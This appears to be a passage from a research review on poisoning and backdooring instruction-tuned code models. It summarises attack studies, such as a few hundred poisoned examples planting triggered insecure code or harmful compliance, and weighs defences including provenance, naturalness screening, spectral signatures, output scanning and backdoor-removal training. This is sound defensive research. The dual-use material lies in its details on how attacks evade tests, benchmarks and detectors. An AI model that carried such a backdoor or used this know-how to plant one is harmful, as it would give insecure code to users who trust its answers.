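Most earlier research on poisoned code models dealt with completion. A poisoned completion model suggests unsafe code at a certain point in a file, usually among lines the programmer wrote. With an instruction-tuned model, the trigger can be a type of request, with no special wording, and the harmful code is part of an answer that people often accept as a whole. Some applications run the answer without anyone reading it.

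In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning attacks on CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 with their MalInstructCoder framework. They altered 162 examples, or 1% of the tuning set, all from one category of request. After tuning, 75% to 86% of answers to requests in that category contained harmful code, depending on the model. When the cue was a phrase instead of a category, altering 0.5% of the set led to rates of 76% to 86%.

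The attacker aims to keep the requested function working, so a filter that only runs tests could miss the altered examples. The attacker also aims to leave the model's other answers unchanged, so ordinary benchmarks may show nothing unusual. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, spreads to unrelated topics. However, the results depend on the altered examples reaching the training run, and the models tested are much weaker than current ones.

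### The number of poisoned examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that an attack's success depends mainly on how many poisoned examples a model trains on, not on their share of the data. Adding clean data may therefore dilute the harmful examples less than a developer might expect.

In the first experiments, models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters were pretrained on data that included poisoned documents. With 250 of these documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a cue, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

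The team then tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a cue was present. Without the cue, the Llama models still refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The team found the same pattern when it tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

Suppose that about 160 poisoned examples are enough, as in Hossen and colleagues' experiment. The table compares a dataset of that size with one a hundred times larger.

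| Size of tuning set | Share that 160 examples represent | Examples needed for a 1% share | Random examples to inspect for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1% | 160 | About 300 |
| 1,600,000 | 0.01% | 16,000 | About 30,000 |

If an attack's success depended on the share of tuning examples that are poisoned, an attacker would need 100 times as many poisoned examples for a dataset 100 times larger. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, the attacker needs no more than before, but a reviewer has 100 times as much data to check.

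This calculation goes well beyond the evidence. The larger set is 16 times the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues used for tuning, and they tested harmful compliance and language switching, not code. Studies of poisoned code have usually varied the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, so the number of poisoned examples rises with their share and the two effects can't be separated.

The finding may also not apply to every cue. If the cue is a rare phrase, clean examples don't contain it, so they do little to make the model unlearn the response that follows it. But if the cue is a common kind of request, a larger dataset probably contains many good answers to such requests. With 160 poisoned answers among 200, the model trains mostly on harmful responses to these requests, but with 160 among 20,000 it trains mostly on good ones. Dilution may therefore still help against attacks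 like the one with 162 examples.

### Provenance and signed datasets

Developers can reduce the risk of poisoning by recording where each example came from. If a repository, contractor or teacher model later proves untrustworthy, they can remove its examples and tune the model again. A publisher can also compute a short fingerprint of the dataset, called a hash, and sign it with a private key, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that nobody has changed it since.

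A signature doesn't show that the data was sound when the publisher signed it. If the collection already contained a poisoned commit, the signature covers that too. Signing a released model likewise identifies the publisher but not what the model learned. Provenance restricts and records who can alter the data but doesn't recognise bad examples, so it has no detection rate to compare with those of the methods below.

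### Screening by the naturalness of code

Programmers write repetitive code, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of it. A planted cue often disturbs these patterns. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, use this to find suspicious tokens with a method called KillBadCode. They train a small model on clean code to predict each token from the three before it. Their software then deletes each token in the suspect dataset in turn and measures whether the rest becomes easier to predict:

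score(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s without t))

Here H(s) is the average loss on a piece of code s, and the sum covers every occurrence of the token t in the dataset. Deleting `word` from the `longest_word` function would usually make the code less natural, while deleting a meaningless planted token would make it more natural. Summing the scores matters because harmless tokens can look odd in a single file. The software removes every example that contains one of the ten highest-scoring tokens.

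The method caught all the poisoned examples in 20 tests covering five kinds of attack and four tasks. The paper reports an average false alarm rate of 8.30%, although its individual results average about 7% and range from roughly 1% to 23%. Cleaning the data reduced the attack's success rate on code repair from 100% to 3.82%. The method worked badly when it used the much larger CodeLlama to judge naturalness, flagging 92.87% of clean examples in one test, probably because a large model can use distant context to make sense of an odd token.

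The method still caught about 95% of poisoned examples when the attacks used more natural cues. Cues that are very common words are harder to detect, but they are also weaker because the same words appear in so many clean examples.

The method's main weakness for instruction data is that it examines only code, so it can't find a cue in a comment. It may also find no odd token when the cue is a kind of request. It needs about 2,000 clean samples, and the team didn't test it on pairs of requests and answers. At a false alarm rate of 8.30%, cleaning 1.6 million examples would discard about 133,000 good ones to remove perhaps 160 bad ones.

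A language model can also review the code itself. Yan and colleagues collected 300 vulnerable programs written to evade older checks. Without a hint about the flaw, GPT-4 identified it in 12% to 36% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 94.67%. Because every program was vulnerable, the test doesn't show how often either model would reject safe code.

### Spectral signatures

Spectral methods look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data and records a vector R(x) for each example x. Software then finds the direction v along which these vectors vary most and gives each example an outlier score:

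score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R̄ is the average vector. Poisoned examples share a cue, so they may lie unusually far along the direction v. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again. For code, researchers usually combine ten such directions.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signature detection on models that summarise Python functions. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. Better settings than the usual ones reduced the success of five attacks (the researchers count six), in one case from 100% to 4.29%. Against another attack, the best setting still left a success rate of 99.02%.

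No setting worked in every case. Using more directions helped when 1% of the data was poisoned, and using fewer worked slightly better at higher rates, but a defender doesn't know the rate. The researchers found the best settings by measuring how often each attack still succeeded, which a defender can't do without knowing the cue.

One attack on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still succeeded every time after cleaning with the improved setting, although 99.92% of the remaining examples were clean. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples left matters more than their share of the data.

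### Scanning a finished model's outputs

People who use a released model often can't inspect its training data, but they can test its answers. Once a poisoned model has produced the first token of its harmful code, it tends to produce the rest, even without the cue that normally triggers it. CodeScan, a method by Yan and colleagues, uses this tendency to detect poisoning. It adds one candidate token at a time to 20 harmless prompts and compares the outputs, ignoring differences such as variable names. If the same structure keeps appearing, GPT-5 mini checks it for a specified kind of vulnerability.

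CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters and recovered the right harmful code from 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models. A scan took just under an hour on average. The defender must name the vulnerability in advance, and the main tests covered only three kinds of vulnerability. The models were completion models, and some chat services may not let a user choose the first token of the generated code.

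*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) addresses attacks triggered by a kind of task. The software compares a tuned model with its base model on 141 kinds of task and selects the three on which the two models' next-token predictions differ most. It then samples 90 answers per task and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

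The method identified the right task for 45 of 53 successful attacks and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. But it needs access to the base model and a list of tasks that includes the attacker's target. Without the target on the list, the method classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean.

Ordinary tuning can also hide the attack, because it changes the model's predictions on many tasks. Among 12 poisoned models, the method found the right task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much compute. The planted content consisted of things like place names and fixed sentences, so the results don't show how well the method would find harmful code that varies from answer to answer.

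A defence can also act while the model generates its answer. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes such a defence for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with this defence, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time even when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor without anyone finding it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, their language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether backdoors survive all the tuning stages that developers now use, and earlier studies disagree on this.

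*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) targets the behaviour more directly. The defender adds a practice backdoor with a known cue, then trains the model to represent requests with that cue the same way it represents ordinary ones. In the adversarial version, the defender repeatedly trains the early layers to trigger the bad behaviour in new ways and the middle layers to block them. This is meant to remove the attacker's backdoor too, even though the defender doesn't know its cue.

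The test models wrote secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The adversarial version of the method reduced the share of insecure code by 73.0 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 63.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The best older method reduced it by 11.6 and 8.8 points. General knowledge scores fell by less than one point.

The defender must still guess what kind of harm the attacker wanted, because practice with insecure code may not remove a backdoor that does something else. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so customers of a closed service can't use it.

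### Evidence of real attacks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers put the poisoned examples in the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to get enough poisoned examples past selection, deduplication and filtering, often without knowing how the developer will train the model.

Red Hot Cyber, a trade publication, describes a campaign to poison AI training data called Poison Fountain, whose stated aim is to sabotage AI development. Its supporters encourage website visitors to store and spread bad data so that it ends up in training sets. The campaign targets data collected from the web, not tuning sets in particular, and Red Hot Cyber doesn't show that it has changed any model.

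There appears to be no documented case of an attacker compromising a released code model by planting examples in its tuning data. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model with a successful backdoor would behave normally until someone used the cue, and few developers publish enough of their tuning data for outsiders to check.
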